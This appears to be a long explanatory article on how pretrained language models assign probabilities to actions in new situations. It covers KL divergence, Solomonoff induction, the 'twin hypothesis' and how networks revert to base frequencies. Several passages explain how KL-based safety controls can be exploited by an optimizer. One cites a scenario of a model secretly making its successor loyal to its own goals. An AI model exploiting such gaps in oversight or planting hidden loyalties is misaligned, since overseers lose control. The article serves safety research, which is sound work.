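# How pretrained language models assign probability to actions in unprecedented situations

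## What a pretrained model predicts and what counts as an unprecedented situation

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, they adjust billions of numbers in a neural network to make it predict a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, as well as it can. Later stages turn the network into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. A base model is the network before those later stages, trained only to predict text.

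A lot of text describes people doing things, so a base model's predictions about text are also, indirectly, predictions about conduct. Given a story opening in which a cashier finds a stranger's wallet, the model assigns some probability to the cashier handing it in, some to the cashier pocketing it, and some to a change of subject. The probabilities of all possible continuations make up its predictive distribution. The model produces such a distribution even for a situation no one has ever been in, because it computes a full set of probabilities for any input. Several methods for keeping AI systems safe use these probabilities as a stand-in for human judgement. Whether they are reliable enough for that use in new situations depends on what pretraining makes a model match.

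Real base models don't quite fit the definition, because their training data may include other models' output and exam-style questions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats base models as raw models that generate text from their training data alone, but adds that nobody can rule out that recent ones, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on other language models' output. Many base models also go through "midtraining", a final stage of training on selected data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion more that included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions.

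### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

In training, the network processes real text, and its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6 nats. Pretraining reduces the average loss over the data, which is called the cross-entropy.

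Cross-entropy has two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the data + KL(data ‖ model)

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Since the entropy of the data is fixed, when training lowers the cross-entropy, it lowers KL(data ‖ model) by the same amount. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that no one can measure this divergence directly, because no one knows the true distribution of the data. But we can estimate the cross-entropy on fresh text, and it is an upper bound on the divergence.

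### The order of the two distributions

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the asymmetry matters a good deal. Suppose a bank teller steals from the till on one shift in a million and follows procedure on the rest. A model that puts the chance of theft on a given shift at one in a hundred overestimates it by a factor of ten thousand.

KL(teller ‖ model) = 0.000001 · ln(0.000001/0.01) + 0.999999 · ln(0.999999/0.99) ≈ 0.010 nats

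KL(model ‖ teller) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats

Pretraining reduces the first quantity, which barely rises when the model overestimates how often the teller steals. If the teller never steals, the first quantity stays at 0.010 and the second becomes infinite. If the rates are reversed, so that the teller steals on one shift in a hundred and the model assigns that a probability of one in a million, the training loss penalizes the mistake eight times as heavily. This is why *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a measure of coverage. A model must put probability wherever the data has some, but is penalized little for putting a bit extra elsewhere.

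Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, base a safety argument on this asymmetry. They consider a demonstrator, meaning the person or people whose behaviour a model learns to predict, and an imitator, the resulting model. Training can typically ensure only that KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) is small. They show that an AI agent can stay close to the imitator and still have an infinite KL(agent ‖ demonstrator). In their proof, the demonstrator never performs some act, while the imitator and the agent both perform it with the same tiny probability. The agent matches the imitator exactly, and the imitator is an excellent model of the demonstrator, but the divergence is infinite because the agent can do something the demonstrator never would.

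The opposite error is possible too. Chen and colleagues work through a case in which an event is so rare that the data may well contain no instance of it. A model that simply copies observed frequencies then gives the event a probability of zero, and its divergence from the truth is infinite. (A Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses, avoids the zero.)

### Contexts the data never contains

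The divergence over whole texts is the sum of the divergences in each context, weighted by how often that context occurs in the data. Suppose a context occurs once in a billion, people always do the same thing in it, and a model gives that action a probability of one in a million. The model predicts very badly in that context, with a divergence of 13.8 nats, but this adds only 0.000000014 nats to the total, too little to detect in a training run. A context that never occurs has a weight of zero, so the model's predictions there don't affect the loss.

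Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give a small example of this. They trained a small network on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a ever follows a b. The researchers then gave the network openings that already broke the ordering rule, which have probability zero in the training data, and checked whether it would still make the counts match. It did so 43.7% of the time. Two other networks, one given extra training to help with these openings and one given extra training to do worse on them, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently from the first. Something other than the loss therefore determined how the networks handled these openings. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the built-in tendency of an architecture and training method to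 prefer some solutions over others. They also prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to the data distribution in KL divergence and still lack a property that shows only in contexts that are possible but very rare.

A model's own output can also lead it into an unprecedented situation. In a long passage, each token it generates becomes part of the context for the next, and small errors accumulate. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a worst-case bound under which even a small cross-entropy gives little control over what the model generates.

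### From token probabilities to action probabilities

Safety arguments concern actions, but a model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens. To calculate the probability of an action, we multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each wording, each conditioned on the tokens before it, and then add the results for all wordings that amount to the same action.

Suppose a story begins, "At midnight the warehouse's sorting robot began ordering parts for a second robot. The night manager". The figures below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

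| Wording | Probability of each word in turn | Product |
|---|---|---|
| shut it down | 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.95 | 0.057 |
| switched it off | 0.08 × 0.50 × 0.90 | 0.036 |
| pulled the plug | 0.03 × 0.70 × 0.80 | 0.017 |
| Turning off the robot, total | | 0.110 |

The continuation "called head office" might have a probability of 0.070, higher than any single line of the table. Turning off the robot is still the likelier action, because the probabilities in the table sum to 0.110. That sum is a lower bound, since there are other ways to describe switching off a machine. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the probability that falls outside the listed options "unexpressed mass", and here it is 0.82.

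Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, wrote the same sum down as a formula for their survey of moral choices, which put 1,367 scenarios to 28 models. They call it the action likelihood:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over all token sequences s in c(a)

Here x is the scenario with its possible actions, a is one of those actions, and c(a) is the set of all token sequences that express a choice of a. Phrasing also affects a model's response, so Scherrer and colleagues average the result over several question forms and call the average the marginal action likelihood. They acknowledge that the analyst chooses how much weight each form gets and that this choice can change the answer.

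No one can list every sequence in c(a), so researchers sample answers and count. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this for 22 instruction-tuned models, with 60 samples per scenario. They found that changing details, such as replacing strangers with "your family", typically moved the probability of breaking a moral rule by 5 to 15 percentage points. An action probability therefore applies only to the exact context in which it was measured. Sampling can also easily miss rare acts. An action with a true probability of 1% will be missing from all 60 samples more than half the time, and the acts that worry safety researchers may be far rarer.

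Some evidence suggests that probabilities summed in this way can match how often answers are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and compared each group's total probability with how often it was correct. Base models were well calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a 70% probability were correct about 70% of the time. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs with high scores) broke this match. But calibration is an average over a set of questions, here ordinary test questions with known answers, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate probability in an unusual case outside that set.

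### Four kinds of novelty

Nearly all text is new, so the newness of a text is useless for judging whether the situation it describes is new. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) reports that 98% of ten-token strings from human writing were absent from a 334-billion-token training corpus that predated the writing.

Cohen and colleagues define novelty by events instead. An event is a set of possible histories, for example all those in which the next action will probably send an email to the White House, and it is unprecedented if it has not happened before. This definition is better, but it depends heavily on how events are described, since any situation is unprecedented if described in enough detail. Here, an unprecedented situation is a context containing an event that has not occurred in the data the model learned from. At least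 four kinds of context fit this definition.

The most common kind of unprecedented situation is probably a new combination of familiar parts. The warehouse story is an example. Robots, spare parts, night managers and off switches all appear many times in the training data, and the model can draw on each of them to make a prediction.

Events that happened after the training data ends are another kind of unprecedented situation. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931 and measured surprise, in bits per byte of text, for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose after the cutoff, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some later information leaked past the cutoff, including details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The study measured how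 improbable the events were under the model. It did not measure how well the model would predict people's reactions when given a description of the event, which is more important for conduct.

Some situations can arise only for an AI. For example, Tice and colleagues ask models what they would do if they were designing the training of their own successor and could secretly make it loyal to their own goals. No person has faced this choice, so the training data contains no human example to imitate. It does contain writing about AI, from science fiction to technical papers on AI risk. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given character, such as an AI assistant.

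The last kind is text unlike any other text, such as garbled strings or a single word repeated a thousand times. It may not describe a situation at all. Text with milder damage can still describe an ordinary situation. When Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put typos in 5% of the words in a standard set of exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, though the meaning of the questions hadn't changed.

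### Why "out of distribution" is hard to pin down

Machine-learning researchers usually call an input "out of distribution" when it comes from a different source than the training data. For a network trained only on photographs of dogs, a photograph of a cat is out of distribution. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) defines the term strictly as having probability zero under the training distribution. That definition works for an invented grammar because the experimenter wrote its rules, but nobody wrote the rules for text on the web. The root difficulty, according to Seegmiller and Preum (2026) in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, is that there is no known true distribution over text from which to measure a departure. They could compare user prompts across months and regions because they had samples from each, but they still had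 to rely on proxy measures.

Broad training data makes it harder to define an unprecedented situation. Even before the current generation of models, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reported little consensus on a formal definition of out-of-distribution text. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text blurry for models trained on web-scale data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that image models' apparent success on unfamiliar styles was largely an illusion, because their web-scale training set already covered those styles. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for language models and begin with a toy model trained on clean children's stories, to which any typo is new. Their Llama result is harder to classify because the web is full of misspellings,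 so it is doubtful that the inputs that hurt the model's performance were new to it.

A date cutoff is the cleanest available way to identify unprecedented situations, even though later information can leak into the training data. Without a cutoff, describing how an input is new is more useful than asking whether it is in or out of distribution.

### The claim and its three links

These safety methods include penalties on KL divergence from a base model and quantilizers, which sample from the better-scoring part of a trusted distribution. They rely on an assumption that developers seldom state, which is that any action likely under the base model is acceptable to humans. Cohen and colleagues summarize it as the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". This assumption holds only if three conditions are all met.

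1. The base model predicts people correctly, in new situations as well as familiar ones.
2. What people are likely to do is acceptable.
3. The match between model and people survives when an optimizer searches for whatever scores best.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A model could predict people perfectly and still be a poor guide to conduct, since people lie and steal. Text also follows conventions of its own. In a heist novel, for example, the likely next act is a theft. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a demonstrator who can be trusted not to cause the particular bad outcomes at issue. We have no such assurance about the people who write web text.

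Optimization adds a difficulty that is easy to miss in ordinary sampling. Someone who samples from the model of the bank teller will see a theft on one shift in a hundred. An optimizer that gains from theft can make it certain while diverging from the base model by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The divergence is the same whether one teller in a hundred really steals or the model lacked the data to rule theft out.

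## Why an ideal imitator leaves probability on actions people would never take

A base model might put probability on the wrong actions because its developers trained it too little, but Cohen and colleagues argue that better training would not entirely fix this. They study an ideal learner with unlimited computing power and show that it still keeps some probability on actions the demonstrator would never take, and can keep a good deal in unprecedented situations. Nobody can build this learner, so the result matters for language models only to the extent that trained networks resemble it.

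### Prediction as a weighted mixture

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis h is a complete rule for predicting what the demonstrator does, and it has a starting weight w(h), its prior. The priors sum to one. After a history x, the learner updates each weight according to how well the hypothesis predicted that history:

w(h | x) = w(h) · h(x) / Σ w(g) · g(x)

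Here h(x) is the probability that h gave to the history, and the sum runs over every hypothesis g on the list. The new weight is the posterior. To predict the next action a, the learner averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, using the posteriors as weights:

ξ(a | x) = Σ w(h | x) · h(a | x)

The result, ξ (the Greek letter xi), is a Bayesian mixture.

Suppose a learner has two equally weighted hypotheses about the night manager of a warehouse. Under the first, the manager phones the driver about a late delivery 90% of the time, and under the second, 50% of the time. The manager then phones the driver about each of the next five late deliveries. The probability of that record is 0.590 under the first hypothesis and 0.031 under the second, so their weights become 0.95 and 0.05. The mixture's probability of a phone call about the next late delivery is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.88.

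A mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h on its list by at most ln(1/w(h)) nats, where w(h) is the prior weight of h, however long the history, as Sterkenburg shows in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). The bound holds because the mixture gives every history at least w(h) times the probability that h gives it. If h has a prior of one half, the mixture's total loss is at most 0.69 nats greater than that of h.

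### Solomonoff induction and the simplicity prior

The choice of hypotheses and priors matters a great deal. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis a computer program can express and giving each program of n bits a prior proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. This simplicity prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit. Prediction by the resulting mixture is called Solomonoff induction.

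The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces or recognizes it in a fixed programming language. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly the whole list.

In theory, Solomonoff induction learns very fast. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the shortest program that generates a stream of data is N bits long, the method makes fewer than N errors and then predicts the stream perfectly. In practice nobody can run it, because it needs the output of infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

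Even this method can't identify a single program from a finite record. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) uses the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 as an example. A program that prints successive even numbers gives 10 next, but infinitely many other programs print the same four numbers and then continue differently. The simplicity prior gives most of these programs very little weight, but it gives none of them zero.

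### The twin hypothesis

Cohen and colleagues build their argument from programs that agree with each other up to a certain event and then part ways. Take any program that predicts the night manager. Let E be the event that the warehouse's sorting robot orders parts for a second robot, which has never happened before. Now write a second program, the twin, with two instructions:

- If E has not occurred, run the original program.
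- If E has occurred, predict that the manager approves every request the robot makes.

The twin is a valid program, so it is on Solomonoff's list. It is longer than the original by the descriptions of E and the new rule, plus a few bits for the "if". Cohen and colleagues prove the version in which the new rule is to pursue some goal almost as well as possible, but the same reasoning works for any rule that a program can express.

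Suppose the additions take 10 bits. The prior odds of the twin against the original are then 1 to 2¹⁰, or 1 to 1,024. To update the odds, the learner multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two programs gave to the data. Until E occurs, both programs run the same code on the same input, so they give every action the same probability and the ratio is exactly one:

posterior odds = (1/1,024) × twin(x)/original(x) = 1/1,024

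The odds stay at 1 to 1,024 whether the records cover a week or a million years. Every program on the list has a twin of this kind, so together the twins always hold at least 1/1,024 of the total weight, whichever programs the data favour.

When the robot places its order, the mixture therefore assigns a probability of at least about 0.1% to the manager approving it and everything after it, even if the real manager would never do that. The learner has reasoned correctly, because nobody could rule out the twin from records that end before E.

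KL divergence measures how far a policy of always approving departs from the mixture. Suppose the original program gives approval a probability of one in a million. The first approval adds about 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,024. It also raises the odds in favour of the twin by a factor of a million, to roughly 977 to 1, so the mixture now gives a second approval a probability of 99.9%. The second approval adds 0.001 nats, and later ones add almost nothing. An optimizer can exploit this, because it can keep approving while adding only about 6.9 nats in total. If the mixture instead gave each approval an independent probability of one in a thousand, 100 approvals would add about 690 nats.

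If the manager refuses the order instead, the twin's prediction is wrong and its weight drops to zero. This single observation removes the imitator's uncertainty about this event, but it does not affect twins that switch at other events.

### Why simple odd actions keep more probability

The weight of a twin depends only on how many bits it adds, and that number is the same whether or not any person would follow the new rule. The bit counts in the first two rows of this table are invented. The third is an estimate, since 200 random digits take about 664 bits to write down.

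| What the manager does after E | Extra bits | Weight relative to the original | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every request | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 6.9 nats |
| Approves requests on odd-numbered days and refuses the rest | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 13.9 nats |
| Reads out one particular list of 200 random digits | about 670 | about 1 in 10²⁰² | about 464 nats |

The real manager may be equally unlikely to follow each of the three rules, but the mixture gives the first a thousand times the weight of the second and gives the third almost none. The argument worries Cohen and colleagues because "Maximize this score" is also a short rule.

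Ten bits is a generous assumption, since a single letter in ordinary computer text takes eight. A program written from scratch to recognize a robot ordering spare parts would need far more than ten, although a twin can reuse whatever the original program already contains for recognizing robots and orders. At 100 extra bits, the odds fall to about 1 in 10³⁰ and the penalty rises to 69 nats. The number of odd possibilities that can be likely at once is also limited. Because the weights can't sum to more than one, at most 1,024 combinations of event and rule can have descriptions of 10 bits or fewer. The argument is therefore strong only when both the event and the rule are simple, and one might hope that simple new events run out as data accumulates.

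### Simple new events don't run out

That hope is partly right, because the events that remain unprecedented tend to be more complicated as data grows. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in your second month of life with the simplest new event in the past month. The first might be a smile, while the second might be a meal of persimmons in an airport, which takes longer to describe.

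Their Proposition 2 concerns the speed of this trend. At each time t, take the simplest event that has not yet occurred but will occur later. As t increases, the complexity of that event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including functions that grow extremely slowly. One such function counts the digits in t, then counts the digits in that number. Its value is only 3 when t is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

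The proof uses the simplest event available, the history reaching a certain length T. This happens exactly once, so it is always unprecedented, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing the number T. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. When a car's odometer reaches 100,000 miles, and later a million, each milestone is new, and the second is barely harder to describe than the first, even though the car has covered many more miles by then. A twin can switch its behaviour at a milestone just as easily as at a robot's order.

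However, the proposition puts no limit on how long the wait for the next very simple event may be. The wait could far outlast any conversation or task, so a system that runs for a short time may never encounter such an event. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since their developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This supports the claim that new events keep occurring, but it doesn't show how many bits it takes to describe them.

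### The case that networks resemble the ideal

The training loss gives one reason to expect a resemblance. Suppose a process repeatedly picks a source at random from some collection and generates a text from it. Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a network with the minimum average loss on such texts would predict exactly as a Bayesian mixture over the sources does. It would use the start of a text to infer which sources could have produced it, and weight its predictions accordingly.

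Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this with networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, the data came from random processes for which the exact Bayesian mixture is known. Their largest Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched the mixture's predictions on sequences of 256 symbols, the length it had trained on. It failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, where an LSTM, an older type of network, did better. In another experiment, they trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs. The networks' errors increased with the length of the program that generated the sequence, as they would under a simplicity prior. The researchers suggest that large language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt could be a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction", but they say they can't guarantee that their networks match its universality.

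This does not apply directly to text from the web, because the Bayesian mixture that minimizes the training loss weights each source by its frequency in the data, regardless of program length. If no writer ever behaved like the twin, the twin's weight would be zero. Grau-Moya and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing programs at random, which made short programs more common in their data. For a model trained on human text, a preference for short programs has to come from the network itself.

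Some evidence suggests that networks favor simple functions. Sterkenburg describes work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who set the weights of small networks at random and recorded which functions the networks computed before any training. Simple functions appeared far more often than complicated ones, and a function's frequency roughly halved with each extra bit of its estimated complexity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes a theoretical connection between the size of a network's weights and the length of programs. Signs of the same preference also appear during training. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* followed a Transformer as it learned the same kind of a-and-b strings that Reizinger and colleagues used. The network first learned the simpler rule, putting the a's before the b's, and only later learned to match the counts.

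*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the boldest claim, that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. It uses a language model as a compressor to construct a family of programs, then adds up their weights. The sum is a lower bound on the weight that Solomonoff's full mixture gives to the same text, and training raises it by shortening the compressed text. Zenil and colleagues object that a rising lower bound need not get close to the true value. The programs built from one language model could remain a small part of the full mixture.

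### The objections

Zenil and colleagues also tested real models against the limit on how far a mixture can fall behind any of its hypotheses. A mixture that gives some method a prior of 0.10, for example, can trail that method by at most 3.32 bits. The test used 26 saved versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, to predict streams of digits generated by a fixed class of programs, and compared them with a standard statistical code that ignores program length. After 24 symbols, the best model trailed the code by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. The models also put probability on continuations that none of the programs ever produces.

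These figures rule out a mixture that gives the code a prior of 0.10, but not every mixture. Over 256 symbols, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind the code, as we'd expect from a mixture that gave it a prior between 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192. Other models kept falling further behind, which a mixture that includes the code can't do indefinitely.

Sterkenburg doubts that "approximating Solomonoff induction" means much. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a programming language in which that predictor counts as an approximation of the ideal. Program lengths also depend on the language. Switching from one language to another changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. A twin that needs 10 extra bits in one language might need 1,000 in another, so the figure of 0.1% depends on a choice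 of language that the theory doesn't settle.

Sterkenburg also explains why a computable approximation must lose the ideal's main guarantee. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's earlier work for the conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties.

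The twin argument works for any Bayesian mixture that contains both the original hypothesis and the twin, even if it leaves out other programs, as long as both hypotheses fit the data equally well and the prior gives the twin non-negligible weight. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion for a version of Solomonoff induction that learns from a separate training set. When a prompt has zero probability under the training distribution, several explanations fit the data equally well, so the prediction depends on their priors even with unlimited data.

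A network's architecture plays a similar role to an explicit list of priors. In the same study, a Transformer, an LSTM and Mamba, a newer design, all learned the strings of a's and b's almost perfectly. On openings that broke the ordering rule, the Transformer still matched the counts 66% of the time, the LSTM 38% and Mamba 30%. A simplicity prior shared by all networks would not predict such large differences, so we can't use the length of an odd action's description to calculate how much probability a network leaves on it.

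Li and Teng show that even a network very close to the ideal mixture could behave quite differently from it in a rare situation. Suppose the network's total divergence from the mixture is at most 0.001 bits, and the mixture gives a certain opening a probability of one in a million. After that opening, the network could replace the next 1,000 yes-or-no predictions with coin flips and still stay within the limit. The extra error, averaged over all sources in proportion to their priors, would remain tiny. A network can therefore have an excellent loss and still give an odd action in a new situation far more or far less probability than the ideal mixture would.

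Language models usually give an unseen event a probability above zero, because the last step of their calculation turns scores into positive probabilities. But this step doesn't guarantee any minimum above zero, and it has nothing to do with program length.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic as a machine-learning method and call this the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that it formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that arises there should make us wary of systems that come closer to that standard. This argument is reasonable for a system that keeps considering every explanation consistent with its data, but it is weaker for a network that reaches a low loss by settling on one way of extending familiar patterns. Such a network might give the twin's action almost no probability, or a high probability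 if it has settled on the twin.

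## What neural networks predict when the input is unfamiliar

We can't use the theory of an ideal learner to work out what a trained network will predict from an input unlike its training data, but researchers have measured this directly. They found that many networks fall back on the overall frequencies in their training data, which spreads probability over many answers. Others become more certain, often of a wrong answer.

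### Reversion to the best constant guess

Suppose 60% of the photographs in a training set show dogs and 40% show cats. Someone who had to guess each animal without looking would do best by always giving dogs a probability of 60%. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this the optimal constant solution. It is the prediction that minimizes the average training loss for a network that must ignore its input:

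f* = the f that minimizes (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct answer to example i, and L is the loss. With cross-entropy, the best constant is the set of answer frequencies in the training data, because it brings the KL divergence to zero. For networks that predict a number and a spread around it, the best constant is the average training answer, with a spread that matches the variation in the whole training set.

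Kang and colleagues propose that a network's predictions move towards this constant as its inputs become less like the training data. They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and then tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs. For example, they gave sketches to a network trained to classify photographs, and blurred faces to one trained to estimate age. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small model to tell the new inputs from the old ones. The better this model could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. This held for three loss functions and two main types of network.

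The networks that predicted a spread gave a wider one for unfamiliar inputs. Smaller outputs would not explain this widening, although they would be enough to flatten a classifier's predictions.

All of these networks were classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, or regressors, which predict a number. For the text dataset, a network sorted Amazon reviews into categories. Kang and colleagues did not test text generators.

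### The shrinking signal

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the signal from the previous layer by a set of weights and adds constants called biases. Training tunes the weights to a fairly small set of patterns. An unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so the signal falls further below its usual strength with each layer. If each of five layers passed on only 60% as much of the signal it received as usual, less than 8% of the usual strength would remain at the end. The output would then depend mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

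Kang and colleagues found this weakening in the later layers of small image networks and of a larger one trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. When they calculated what the small networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, the result was close to the optimal constant solution. So the biases store something like the overall frequencies, and the network's output moves toward those frequencies when the input contributes little.

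Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. In one test, they made small adversarial changes to images of handwritten digits, chosen to cause errors. The altered images were less like the training data than the originals, but the network's predictions moved further from the constant and its internal signal grew stronger. Another exception involved the age-estimating network. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away, because the network estimated higher ages for noisier pictures. The researchers suggest it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong signal if it contains a pattern the network has learned. The researchers say they can't yet predict when reversion will occur.

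### Word frequencies in language models

For a language model, the best constant guess is the frequency of each token in the training text, known as the unigram distribution. Commas, full stops and "the" would be near the top. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for this fallback in Pythia 410M, a small open model whose training text is public. The more uncertain the model's prediction, the closer it tended to be to the unigram distribution.

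Stolfo and colleagues traced part of this effect to individual neurons, the units that make up a layer. They fixed one neuron's activity at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. Then they repeated the test while holding constant the part of the output that follows token frequencies. For some neurons, the loss changed much less in the second test, so these neurons must work largely by moving predictions towards or away from token frequencies. The researchers call them token-frequency neurons.

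Some neurons, called entropy neurons, make a prediction flatter or sharper while barely changing which tokens rank highest. Just before a model scores the tokens, it rescales its internal signal to a standard size. An entropy neuron adds a component to the signal that has almost no direct effect on any token's score, but the rescaling then shrinks the rest of the signal. Suppose one token's score is 4 points above another's, which makes it about 55 times as likely. If the rescaling halves all the scores, the gap falls to 2 points and the first token is only about 7 times as likely.

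Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons over 25,600 tokens of web text. When they held the rescaling fixed, the entropy neurons lost much of their effect, while the random neurons lost almost none. The researchers found entropy neurons in five model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. One of these neurons slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right and prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong, a kind of hedging that pretraining rewards.

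A prediction that follows word frequencies is still far from flat. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measures this distance from flat with a score that is 0 when every token is equally likely and 1 when a single token has all the probability. It reports that the score depends on the language of the text, even after allowing for how the text is divided into tokens.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured the pull of word frequencies in newer and larger models, from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They found that a single direction in a model's final layer encodes the unigram distribution, and they argue that token-frequency neurons work by adding to or subtracting from it. A model's prediction is then approximately

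p(token | context) ∝ frequency(token)^λ × fit(token, context)

The exponent λ measures how heavily the prediction relies on frequency. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, frequency multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 1,000 when λ is 1, by about 32 when λ is 0.5, and has no effect when λ is 0.

Liu and colleagues tracked λ through 200 Wikipedia passages. It started high and fell as the context became more informative. When they shuffled the tokens of each passage, λ stayed high throughout. When they joined the beginning of one article to part of another, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. Larger models generally relied less on frequency, and in Llama 3.1 70B λ fell below zero, so the model favoured rarer tokens.

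These measurements concern uninformative text, but a story about an unprecedented situation can be perfectly clear. "The warehouse's sorting robot began ordering parts for a second robot" gives the model a good deal of information about which words may follow, so we should expect little reversion to word frequencies, even though the event is new. When the model predicts conduct, falling back on actions that are common in the training data would matter more.

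The closest evidence comes from models trained further on questions and answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compared models whose further training differed only in the answers given to unfamiliar questions. As test questions became less familiar, the models' answers moved towards the overall distribution of the training answers to unfamiliar questions. When training used rewards instead, one reward rule led to random guesses on unfamiliar questions and another led the model to decline to answer. These results show that reversion can operate on whole responses, at least in models trained beyond the base stage.

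### From repetition to invention

A fallback looks different in generated text. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models for more facts than they could know. One prompt requested 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. The researchers identified three fallback behaviours, which they rank from simplest to most complex:

1. Repetition, in which the model copies what it has already written.
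2. Degenerate text, in which it restates earlier text or follows a pattern with small changes.
3. Invented facts, which are plausible but false.

Stronger models rely more on the later items in this list. In the Pythia family, small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones repeated less and invented more. Training also shifted models this way. Pythia 6.9B mainly repeated facts after its first 2 to 4 billion tokens, then produced more correct answers and more invented ones as training continued. Instruction tuning usually had a similar effect, although Llama 3 70B more often stopped early or changed the subject.

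Ivgi and colleagues asked language models about people who don't exist, such as a made-up comics artist, so that no correct answer was possible. The share of invented answers was about 15% for Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and more than 30% for larger ones. None of the Pythia models declined to answer.

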